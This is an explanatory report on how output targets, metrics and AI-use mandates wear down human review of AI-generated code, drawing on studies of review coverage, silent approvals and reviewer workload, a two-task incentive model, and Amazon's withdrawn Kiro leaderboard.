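# Organizational incentives that wear down review of AI-generated code

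## What code review does and why AI-generated code strains it

In code review, a person examines a change to a computer program before, or soon after, the change becomes part of the product. Most software companies do it, and so do most large open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to read and often depend on volunteers. Review takes skilled people's time. For decades, the time available for reviewing code roughly kept pace with the amount being written, because the same people did both jobs.

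AI models now write most of the new code at several leading firms, while the number of people able to check it has grown far less. AI-generated code here means code that a model wrote wholly or mostly, whether a person prompted each step or an agent (a model that edits files and runs commands by itself) worked alone. A firm that wants the full gain from faster writing has a reason to cut review or let it become less thorough. Output targets, earnings pressure and competition may all strengthen that incentive, though the evidence for each is uneven in quality.

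### The path of a change

In a hypothetical case, an online shop wrongly charges sales tax on gift cards. A developer describes the bug to an AI agent, which searches the codebase (all of the shop's source code), edits three files and adds a test. The test is a short program that simulates buying a gift card and checks that the tax is zero.

The developer then opens a pull request, a proposed change submitted for checking before it enters the codebase. (Meta calls it a diff.) Reviewers see a written description and the lines the change adds and removes. The older tests run along with the new one, in case the repair has broken something else. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the process at Google in the mid-2010s. Developers looked over their own change beside the output of automatic code analyzers before sending it to anyone, and a failed pre-merge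 check blocked the change unless the developer explicitly overrode it.

Human review comes next. A person other than the author reads the change, comments on particular lines, and waits for answers or new versions until satisfied enough to approve it. An approval without any written comment is a silent approval. A program may also examine the change and comment on it, approve it or reject it, which is called automated review. Once the necessary approvals are in, the author merges the change, and other developers start building on it. Release follows minutes or months later, when the shop makes the merged code available to customers. If the change turns out to have removed the tax from everything else, someone submits a revert, a later change that undoes it.

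When an agent writes the code, it is less obvious who the author is. The developer who asked for the gift-card repair may read the result closely, and one could call that a review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found in data from the code-hosting site GitHub that agents' pull requests get either more or less independent review than people's do, depending on whether this kind of reading counts. It seems safer to treat the developer who requested the change as its author, since that person wants it to go through.

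### What review is for

The original purpose of code review was to find defects. In 1976 Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, set out a formal procedure called code inspection, in which a group read code line by line in long meetings. Its six stages were planning, overview, preparation, the meeting itself, rework and follow-up. Inspections found defects, but they were slow. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), cite an estimate that scheduling alone wasted a fifth of the time a traditional inspection took. Open-source contributors were scattered across the world and could not meet, so they sent their changes to mailing lists. Review tools then added some structure to that looser style. Today's lightweight review is informal, happens inside a tool, and lets author and reviewer work at different times. The industry therefore traded thoroughness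 for speed long before AI, and mostly did so knowingly.

Two studies show what reviewers did under the lightweight system. Both predate the spread of AI-generated code, so they are useful mainly as a baseline.

At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Programmers most often ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing (44%), slightly ahead of improving the code in ways that do not affect correctness, such as readability (39%). But 29% of the comments were about such improvements, and only 14% were about defects. Most of the defects were small logic errors, and only five comments concerned security. The sample came from discussions with at least two comments, so it excluded changes that received none. The counts also do not measure the value of each comment, since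 one that prevents a data leak matters more than many about variable names.

Google's reviews were lighter still. Sadowski and colleagues studied logs of about 9 million reviewed changes from 2014 to 2016. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review took less than four hours. Most changes drew no comment apart from the approval, so silent approval was normal at a firm with a strong review culture years before AI wrote much code. A high rate of silent approvals is therefore weak evidence of neglect, at least when the changes are small. All 44 engineers who answered a survey about a recent change called code review valuable, though only two said that the comments had found a bug.

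An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that other developers could understand. Zhang (2019), in *Notes on Paper "Modern Code Review"*, a reader's summary of the study, puts readability first among the purposes of review, followed by education, maintaining norms, gatekeeping and preventing accidents. Review also improves design, because a colleague may know a better way to do the job. It spreads knowledge too. Newer Google developers received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving ones, and some Microsoft managers used review to train backups for parts of the code that only one or two people understood.

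The remaining purpose of code review is to assign responsibility. Managers at Microsoft wanted to prevent anyone from changing the code in secret, and Google required approval from an owner of the affected files. After a proper review, at least two people can answer for a change.

These findings support arguments both for and against having AI review code. If human reviewers mostly caught untidy code and small slips, a machine could take over much of that work with little loss. But a machine's approval does not teach a colleague how the code that handles taxes works or provide a second person who can answer for the change.

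### The arithmetic of review time

A short formula gives the human attention available:

human minutes per change = (reviewers × weekly review hours × 60) ÷ changes per week

Ten reviewers who each spend five hours a week on review have 3,000 minutes between them, enough for 100 changes at 30 minutes each. If AI tools raise output to 200 changes a week and the team stays the same size, the firm has five basic responses, which it can combine.

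| Response | Result at 200 changes a week |
|---|---|
| Add hours | Each reviewer gives 10 hours, or the firm finds 10 more reviewers |
| Shorten reviews | Each change gets 15 minutes |
| Let the queue grow | The backlog rises by 100 changes a week; after four weeks, clearing it would take the whole team four weeks |
| Skip some reviews | 100 changes merge unread, and human review coverage (the share of merged changes that a person reviewed) falls to 50% |
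| Automate | A program checks 100 changes and people check the other 100 |

Some of these are much easier to notice than others. Extra hours show up in calendars and budgets, and authors waiting for review complain. Shorter reviews leave almost no trace, because an approval after 15 minutes looks the same in the log as an approval after 30. A firm that never chooses among the five will probably drift toward shorter reviews.

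Google's developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing code in late 2016. With about 25,000 developers and 20,000 changes each workday, that comes to around 48 minutes of review per change. The estimate is rough because the figures cover slightly different periods and groups of people, but it suggests that 30 minutes is a reasonable planning figure rather than a generous one.

In the summer of 2026, Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). The median respondent reported 6 to 10 hours of reviewing a week, two or three times the earlier Google average. The gap isn't evidence of a trend, because Google measured activity in its tools, while these developers worked at a different firm and estimated their own hours. Still, about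 a third of those asked how they had adapted said they were setting aside more time for review.

### How much new code AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the newest detailed first-hand figure. Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Company leaders have also cited 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80% figure counts only lines merged to production.

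In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the results (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a figure of 80% for his company. By October, Pichai was saying that the percentage had lost its relevance at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, 2026).

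All three companies sell AI models, so they have a commercial interest in a high number. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, pointed out that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing the week before its post appeared. The three are also unusual firms, and nobody has measured the share for the software industry as a whole. The 1,149 technology professionals surveyed by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025, but that figure uses a looser definition and covers an older period. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI use in 17% of pull requests in open-source AI projects by mid-2026, which is a minimum because much AI use leaves no mark.

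The amount of code matters more to reviewers than the share written by AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. That warning is fair, but someone still has to read the lines, whether or not they were worth writing. An engineer who spent five hours a week reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need 40 hours to read eight times as much at the same pace.

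Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck and explains this by Amdahl's law, the computing rule that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If review took a fifth of the time needed to deliver a change, even instant writing could make delivery at most five times faster, and any further gain would have to come from spending less time on review. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent, told Fortune (2026) much the same and said that Anthropic had responded with a team of AI reviewers.

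### Harder to check as well as more of it

The formula treats all changes as alike, but a change probably needs more minutes of review than it used to, while fewer minutes are available. Newman and colleagues found that, among developers who had worked before AI-assisted coding, 60% now encountered overlarge pull requests more often and 13% less often. For subtly incorrect code, 40% encountered it more often and 26% less often.

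Authors' weaker grasp of their own code may matter more than either. Bacchelli and Bird found that understanding a change was the hardest part of reviewing it, and that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. When reviewers could not understand a change by reading it, they often asked the author, which works only if the author understands it. In the 2026 survey, 49% said they now more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, while 26% said they met them less often. One interviewee described asking a colleague why they had done something a certain way and learning that the AI had done it and the colleague had left it like that.

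Respondents said that pull request descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before, perhaps because AI models write descriptions readily. They reported no overall change in how often pull requests lacked evidence of testing. These are perceptions at one company, and fewer than 330 people answered each of the before-and-after questions. The general direction is still clear enough, since 56% said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier.

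### Reallocation and erosion

A firm that spends less human time reviewing each change may be reallocating attention deliberately or letting review erode. In a deliberate reallocation, someone with the authority decides that certain changes need less human reading, or a different kind, and moves reviewers' attention to where it is more useful. In erosion, checks lapse without anyone deciding that they are unnecessary. The rules may still require a careful reading, but reviewers no longer have time for one.

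Before the AI boom, Google had already reallocated some review work to automatic analyzers. They checked things like formatting so that reviewers could concentrate on whether the code was understandable. Engineers could mark a result as not useful, which helped Google learn which analyzers worked poorly, and it fixed or switched off those that collected too many marks.

Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Whether or not it is wise, this is a deliberate policy that someone can defend, test or withdraw, whereas nobody can withdraw a habit of skimming code.

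Both processes appear to be happening at the company Newman and colleagues studied. Seven in ten respondents said their reviewing had moved toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, which sounds like reallocation. Some interviewees welcomed this shift because AI tools now cleared away the small faults first. But 47% of respondents also said they fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often than before, against 19% who said less often, so many reviewers were missing a standard they still held. One interviewee complained that leaders assumed AI could finish a task in 40 minutes and that time for code review was "not factored into anything".

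The two are hard to tell apart from outside, since both can produce faster approvals and fewer comments. The difference still matters, as the example of ten reviewers with 200 changes a week shows. Their team lead might decide that 100 of the changes, all corrections to help pages, can merge without a human reader, so the other 100 keep their 30 minutes each. If nobody makes that decision, reviewers still average 15 minutes per change, but they spend as long on a help page correction as on code that handles customers' card numbers.

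## What happens to human review when AI raises output

A real company has faced the ten reviewers' problem on a larger scale. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software to businesses emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months. The firm measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month, which gave engineers a reason to care more about merging than about reviewing.

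*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He, Agarwal and colleagues, tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests through one company's records from January 2024 to April 2026. The company shared its data but took no part in the analysis. Because it set no limits on the use of AI tools, conditions there were close to ideal for raising output and perhaps difficult for review.

### How much output rose

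The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI's contribution to this increase is harder to determine because the developers who adopted AI early were already more productive than their colleagues.

He and colleagues therefore used a staggered difference-in-differences design. This compares the change in a developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose one developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting, a rise of 30%, while the coworkers go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. The estimated effect of AI is then 1.3 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.18, an increase of about 18%. The design is staggered because developers started in different months, which helps to separate the effect of AI from anything that happened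 to the whole company at once.

The method assumes that, without AI, the output of developers who adopted it would have changed in the same way as their colleagues' output. Output showed no upward trend in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption, but some developers may still have begun using AI and working harder in the same month. The main estimate is a 12% rise when a developer first used AI, growing to about 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods, which never use existing AI users as the comparison group, gave average effects of 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. AI probably raised output, but the amount is uncertain.

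Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. Since output per developer about doubled, the number of active authors must also have grown by about half. The company therefore added reviewers roughly as fast as it added authors, and each reviewer's load about doubled because each author's output did. Lines of code changed per developer rose a little faster, from 5,246 a month to 12,505.

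### Fewer changes get a human reader

Human review coverage at the company fell from 89% to 68%. Automated review coverage rose from about 19% to about 84%, overtaking human coverage within months of the email. By the end, therefore, at least 52% of changes were getting both kinds of review, and at most 16% were getting neither.

The percentages don't show how much the total grew, so the table starts with 100 changes and applies the 3.1-fold growth. The counts are approximate because the shares and the growth figure may not start from exactly the same months.

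| What human reviewers did | Before: 100 changes | After: 310 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with at least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

The company's reviewers therefore did more reviews than before, even counting only those in which they wrote something. But the number of changes merged or closed without any human review grew about ninefold.

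People do not seem to have skipped AI-generated code in particular. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those that the company had labelled as AI-authored were as likely as the others to receive human review.

Data from open-source AI projects point the same way. Bodkin and colleagues examined the repositories of 224 organizations in early 2024 and again from late 2025 to mid-2026. Human review coverage stayed near 80% throughout for changes with no detectable AI use, but was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI. In June 2026, the figures were 79% and 71%.

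The gap depends on how projects are weighted. If every change counts equally, a few projects that merge a lot of AI-generated code with little review pull the AI figure down. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted each project by its number of core contributors, both June figures came to 78%. The typical contributor's project seems to review AI-generated code about as often as other code, while some of the projects that merge the most of it review less. Undetected AI use puts some AI-generated code in the other group, which would make any real gap look smaller.

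Review coverage was much lower for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from about 5% to 15%. Part of the drop in coverage came from projects entering the data. Among projects active throughout, coverage for these accounts fell only to around 40%. The researchers also did not check what the accounts were submitting, and some of it may be routine updates that don't need human review.

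Newman and colleagues found little sign of falling review coverage in their survey at a large software company. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 19% of respondents said changes merged more often without a review they had wanted to give, and 14% said less often, a difference too small to be conclusive. A large fall in coverage across a whole organization is therefore well documented at one firm, but there is not enough evidence to assume that most firms have had one.

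### Lighter review of the changes people do read

Broader evidence also suggests that human reviews have become lighter. At the company with the doubling target, the share of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers apparently had a fixed amount of close attention to give and approved most of the extra changes without it.

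There are more innocent explanations. Silent approval can be normal for small changes, as it was at Google. An AI reviewer may also have caught the small faults that people used to point out, leaving human reviewers with less to write. The first explanation is weaker here, because the median change grew from 35 lines to 61 and the fall took place within one firm. The second is quite plausible, but nobody can test it from approval logs alone. AI-authored changes drew about 9% more human comments than the same author's other changes of similar size, so reviewers were not simply approving them without scrutiny.

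In the open-source projects, people wrote about four comments per thousand lines on the changes they reviewed in early 2024. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 1.8 for changes without detected AI use and 1.4 for changes with it. Much of this drop is due to larger changes. Comments per reviewed change, calculated from the totals that Bodkin and colleagues report, fell by only about a quarter over the same period, from about 1.45 to 1.1, with almost no difference between the two groups.

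The choice between those figures depends on whether the extra lines needed reading. AI models often write more lines than a person would for the same job, and the line counts also include machine-generated files and copied-in libraries. A fall of a quarter therefore seems the safer estimate of how much less reviewers said about a typical change. Even by that estimate, reviewers said less although each change contained more code.

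Logs don't show whether a reviewer was hurried or tired, so the survey by Newman and colleagues is more useful here. In it, 41% of respondents felt pressure to review faster at least half the time. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 42% felt this pressure more often and 13% less often. Interviewees attributed it to the number of waiting changes, team culture, and not wanting to hold up colleagues. One said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

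About 35% of respondents also said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Some 56% found review more mentally draining than before (24% disagreed), and 53% had less patience and focus for it (19% disagreed). One interviewee, who had been asked to stay fully in control of the code, described suddenly losing the patience to read it line by line.

Reviewers used to read a reliable colleague's changes less rigorously, which saved time for riskier ones. Now they often cannot tell how closely that colleague read the AI's code, and one interviewee said that every change needed as much scrutiny as an intern's code.

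Only 9% of those invited took the survey. Developers unhappy with review may have been more willing to answer, and comparisons with the past depend on memory. On the other hand, three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, so any commercial bias would probably make the findings more positive.

More than half of respondents (57%) had become more selective about what they looked at within a change, and 36% were judging a change's risk more often before deciding how closely to read it. This may be sensible, but it is uncoordinated. Two reviewers on the same team can make opposite choices about what to skip, and their manager may not know about either choice.

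### Longer queues, and the limits of AI help

Slower delivery gives managers a direct reason to change how review works. A study by He and colleagues measured the time from the first saved version of a change to its merging. The 90th percentile, which only the slowest tenth of changes exceeded, rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours and then fell.

Delivery recovered because fewer changes went through human review, not because human review got faster. For changes that received a written human comment, the 90th percentile time peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Late in the period, the company began letting an AI reviewer approve some changes automatically, so the shift away from human review was deliberate for at least those changes. It is unclear from the records how much of the earlier decline in human review was planned.

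Newman and colleagues found no evidence that AI helps by making human reviewers faster. They asked respondents whether and how often they had used AI for review, and whether and how often they had seen AI-generated comments on changes they reviewed. None of these four measures was associated with less difficulty keeping up with reviews, or with a smaller increase in that difficulty since AI-assisted coding arrived. Respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty (r = 0.16).

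The most likely explanation is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realizing that reviews could take eight hours a day. The null result therefore does not show that AI review is useless, since the same people might have been further behind without it. Among respondents, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. The comparison was also limited because only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review.

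Even so, the result suggests that giving reviewers AI tools is not enough to close the gap. This may be partly because AI comments create extra work. Of the respondents who answered questions about them, 89% had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, and after relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient.

### How much of the gain reaches a release

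If Amdahl's law applies to the whole path from writing code to releasing it, the gains from AI should shrink along the way. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, then compared what the two did next. Some of the data came from inside Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools.

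The researchers estimated separate effects for autocomplete, for agents that work alongside a developer, and for agents that work alone. Added together, they come to:

| Measure of output | Level after adoption (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests opened | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

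The figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone, because they cannot publish a release themselves.

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues used a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimated how easily one can replace the other, a quantity that economists call the elasticity of substitution. At zero the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and higher values mean easier replacement. Their estimate was 0.25, which is low. In the standard form of such a model, if human effort stays fixed and the previous stage's output grows by a factor of g, then:

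growth factor at the next stage = (0.75 ÷ g³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

In the researchers' model, tripling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 53%. A tenfold increase raises it by 59%, and adding even more code has no noticeable further effect. The researchers call the model highly stylized and fitted it only to the autocomplete results, so the exact ceiling deserves little weight. The general pattern is more informative, with additional code adding very little output once human effort is scarce.

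Demirer and colleagues name human review as one of the bottlenecks but did not measure it. Most of the shrinkage in output gains happens before anyone opens a pull request, and some of that is probably just AI's wordier code. Testing and product decisions can also cause delay between the pull request and the release. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of what ships, because a project that releases an update monthly makes twelve releases a year however much new code each one contains.

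At the company with the doubling target, merged pull requests per engineer more than doubled, probably in part because many changes no longer had to wait for a human reviewer. But other bottlenecks may remain after review. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, yet Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. A firm that cuts review to ship faster may gain less than it would expect from its count of merged changes.

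### What reverts miss

A manager at the company could reasonably reply that quality doesn't seem to have suffered, since the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly over the period. If lighter review had let through many obvious faults, developers would have had to undo more of their work, so the decline is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

The share of changes that are reverted is weak evidence that quality held steady, partly because it can stay flat while the number of faults grows. Suppose a firm merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 20 of them. If it later merges 3,000 and reverts 60, the share is still 2%, but its customers have run into three times as many faults. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests.

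A revert also requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change, and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. Suppose the online shop's repair to its gift-card code also rounds some refunds down by a cent. An accountant might notice four months later, when other code already depends on the repair, so a developer would fix the rounding with a new change. A security hole that no attacker has found leads to neither a revert nor a fix. The same is true of code that works but is needlessly hard to understand, though it makes more work for whoever has to modify it, perhaps years later. With fewer people reading the code, there may also be fewer chances to notice a fault.

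Bug fixes might reveal some problems that reverts miss. Pull requests that looked like bug fixes from their titles rose 2.6 times per developer, faster than pull requests as a whole. Developers could have had more time for old bugs, or they could have been repairing new ones. To find out, He and colleagues looked at what developers did in the week after merging a change. Those who had merged an AI-authored change were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. They were busier in general, with no clear sign of extra repair work.

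This check is helpful but coarse. It counts only fixes by the original author, and the researchers could not see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change. They also had no bug reports or records of service failures, which would be the most direct evidence of harm to users.

### Which steps are measured and which are inferred

Taken together, the four studies suggest a sequence, though no single study followed all of it.

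| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| AI leads developers to submit more code | Measured in two studies; the size of the effect is uncertain |
| Each reviewer has more to review | Measured at one firm; developers at another report it |
| Reviewers feel hurried and tired, and read less closely | Self-reported at one firm; falling comment rates elsewhere fit it but do not prove it |
| Changes wait longer for human review | Measured at one firm |
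| The firm sends more changes past human reviewers | Measured at one firm; that it did so because of the queue is inferred |
| More faults reach users | Inferred; the revert data do not show it |

Overload cannot fully explain the fifth step, because the company was using AI reviewers widely before the load on its human reviewers peaked. Automated coverage overtook human coverage within months of the June 2025 email, but much of the growth in output came in early 2026. Enthusiasm for AI probably played a part, and managers may have thought the tools had become good enough to take over some of the work. It seems likely that the company adopted AI reviewers for several reasons, and that the pressure of the review queue then made it easy to let them do the work of human reviewers.

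The most useful evidence for the last step would be a comparison of how often human-reviewed and unreviewed changes later failed. None of the four studies made this comparison. A simple version could mislead, because a sensible firm exempts its safest changes from human review first. Those changes would then fail less often even if human review were preventing many faults in the rest.

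## How targets and performance measures shift effort away from review

The company that set out to double its output measured that output by counting merged pull requests. Its developers also spent part of each week reviewing one another's code, which this measure left out. Many jobs combine work that an employer can count with work that it can't, and economists have a standard model of what happens when pay depends on the count.

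### A model with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces the problem with a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect what the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear writing. Factories that pay by the piece face a similar risk, since workers can raise the count by lowering quality or mistreating shared machines.

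In the model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each task. Here t₁ is effort spent writing code, which the firm measures, and t₂ is effort spent reviewing it. The worker's personal cost, C(t₁, t₂), includes things like fatigue and lost leisure. The firm pays a fixed wage plus a reward of α₁ for each unit of writing and α₂ for each unit of reviewing. A worker who does some of both adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more equals its personal cost:

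α₁ = C₁ and α₂ = C₂

C₁ and C₂ are the costs of one more unit of writing and one more unit of reviewing.

Suppose that an hour of either task is equally tiring, so that the cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. Then C₁ = C₂, and the worker will do both tasks only if α₁ = α₂. If the firm cannot measure reviewing, α₂ is zero, so α₁ must be zero as well. Any reward for writing, however small, leads the worker to stop reviewing. Under a fixed wage, the worker has no financial reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the hours as the manager asks. (Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus.)

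That result is extreme because it leaves out developers' other reasons to review, such as interest, duty and their standing with colleagues. A milder example, with invented numbers, includes these reasons. A developer divides 40 hours a week between writing and reviewing code. Apart from pay, an hour of writing is worth $10 to the developer in satisfaction. Reviewing is worth $30 an hour at first, but this falls by $2 with each hour spent on it. With no bonus, the developer stops reviewing after 10 hours, when another hour would be worth $10 (30 − 2 × 10), the same as an hour of writing.

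The firm now pays a bonus of b dollars for each merged pull request, and each one takes h hours to write. An hour of writing therefore earns an extra b ÷ h dollars, and the developer stops reviewing sooner:

review hours = 10 − b ÷ (2h), or zero if that is negative

| Bonus per merged change | Hours to write one | Writing hours | Review hours | Changes written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 30 | 10 | 15 |
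| $20 | 2 | 35 | 5 | 17.5 |
| $40 | 2 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| None | 1 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| $20 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

In the last two rows, AI has halved the time needed to write a change. This alone does not alter how the developer divides the week. But each hour of writing now earns twice as much, so the $20 bonus, which used to halve the developer's reviewing, now eliminates it. A firm that adopts AI tools without changing its bonus scheme in effect strengthens the incentive to write code instead of reviewing it.

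The reward does not have to be money. In their study of one company, He and colleagues describe an email and a metric but do not mention a bonus. Developers may still reasonably expect a number that their chief technology officer cares about to affect promotions.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how large the reward for the measured task should be when the firm cannot measure the other one. It is proportional to:

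B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what the firm gains from a little more writing and a little more reviewing. The ratio in brackets is the amount of reviewing the worker gives up for each extra unit of writing. The firm should therefore reward writing for its own value minus the value of the reviewing it displaces, and reduce the reward further if measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes uncertain pay. If the displaced reviewing is worth more than the writing, the best reward is negative.

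The ratio is negative when doing one task makes the other easier, and the reward should then be higher. This is plausible in software, because someone who has just reviewed a colleague's change to the code that calculates tax can probably write the next change faster. Writing and reviewing compete for time within a week, but over a year each may make the other easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result, that a fixed wage with no bonus can be best, also depends on the unmeasured task being essential. Unreviewed code usually has some value, so for software the model supports weakening rewards for output more clearly than removing them.

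### Who benefits from a careful review

Developers may review too little even where nobody sets a target. Suppose an extra hour of careful reading saves a ten-person team six hours of later repairs, spread evenly across its members. The team gains five hours, but the reviewer spends an hour and gets back only 36 minutes. If all ten members make the same calculation, they will skim. Some of the benefit may also go to people who have not yet joined the company.

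*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes et al., 2026) describes a similar situation in open-source projects as a tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each user bears only part of the harm. Contributors benefit from generating code with little effort, while reviewers have to check it. Communities have often avoided such tragedies by making and enforcing their own rules, and some projects now limit the size of pull requests or ask contributors to explain their code. A firm should find this easier than volunteers do, because its managers can assign review time and pay for it.

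*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, found that reviewers' willingness to spend time on an AI-generated change depended on whether it came with reasons, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer for it after the merge. When these were missing, the reviewer had to supply them or send the change back. Reviewers did not reject AI-generated changes on principle. Respondents were answering about hypothetical cases and their own habits, so they may have described themselves too favorably.

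Reviewing also benefits the reviewer, and AI may be reducing that benefit. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of developers said that review now felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, while 19% disagreed. Half said it had become less valuable for learning new approaches to coding, while 28% disagreed. One interviewee felt like "just a pass through back to these LLMs". In the worked example, even with no bonus, a fall in the starting value of reviewing from $30 to $20 an hour would cut the developer's review time from 10 hours to 5.

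Another interviewee kept hearing developers ask, "When do I do my own work?" The question implies that reviewing is someone else's work, which is an understandable view if developers get no credit for it.

The problem can get worse when a request for review goes to a group, because each member may leave it to the others (the bystander effect). *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes an experiment at Meta in which software picked one of the three most suitable people at random whenever an author had asked only a group. This largely removed the effect, and changes that already had a named reviewer did not take significantly longer.

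Sharing responsibility for review does not always weaken it. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (2026) found that at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, review requests sent to a group were associated with fewer regressions (new faults in features that used to work) than requests sent to an individual, with little or no difference in speed. The comparison was observational, so the groups may have handled different kinds of changes. They may also have had a habit of passing each change to whoever knew that code best. A group with good habits may therefore do better than one named reviewer.

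### Targets, mandates and leaderboards

A target for merged pull requests does not count reviewing, and careful review lowers the number merged in the short run. A reviewer who asks for a rewrite can push a change into next month's figures, and one who rejects the change removes it from the count altogether. Everyone on the team can see who is holding things up.

Such targets also seem to affect individual performance reviews. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues mentioned a need "to merge 3 PRs a week", and interviewees thought their managers may give such numbers more weight in assessments. The research covered a single company, and nobody knows how common these quotas are.

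Other firms have set rules about using AI, and He and colleagues give two examples from 2025. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. A developer could satisfy either rule by using AI to review code, so the rules do not obviously favor writing code over reviewing it. Their effect on review is unknown. They may do more harm if a firm raises its expectations without giving people time to learn. Earlier interview research cited by He and colleagues found that this can undermine the gains a mandate is meant to produce.

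Measures of AI use can encourage unnecessary work. Amazon had an internal leaderboard, Kirorank, that scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI development platform. Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that some employees had agents perform unnecessary tasks to climb the rankings, at Amazon's expense. People call this tokenmaxxing, after tokens, the small pieces of text that firms count to measure AI use. Amazon withdrew the leaderboard and said it had never been a formal or approved tool.

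This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Activity on Kiro may have been a fair sign of who was working productively with AI until people had a reason to produce activity for its own sake.

On October 27, 2026, Amazon published a memo to its engineers about a revised guideline for their role. Terkowitz (2026) introduced the memo in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported in November that the revised guideline put results for customers above how much AI engineers use. In the memo, the company's senior engineers called several measures "deeply flawed", including token use, AI adoption, and counts of code changes and reviews. They warned that using these measures as targets could raise costs and make software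 more complex.

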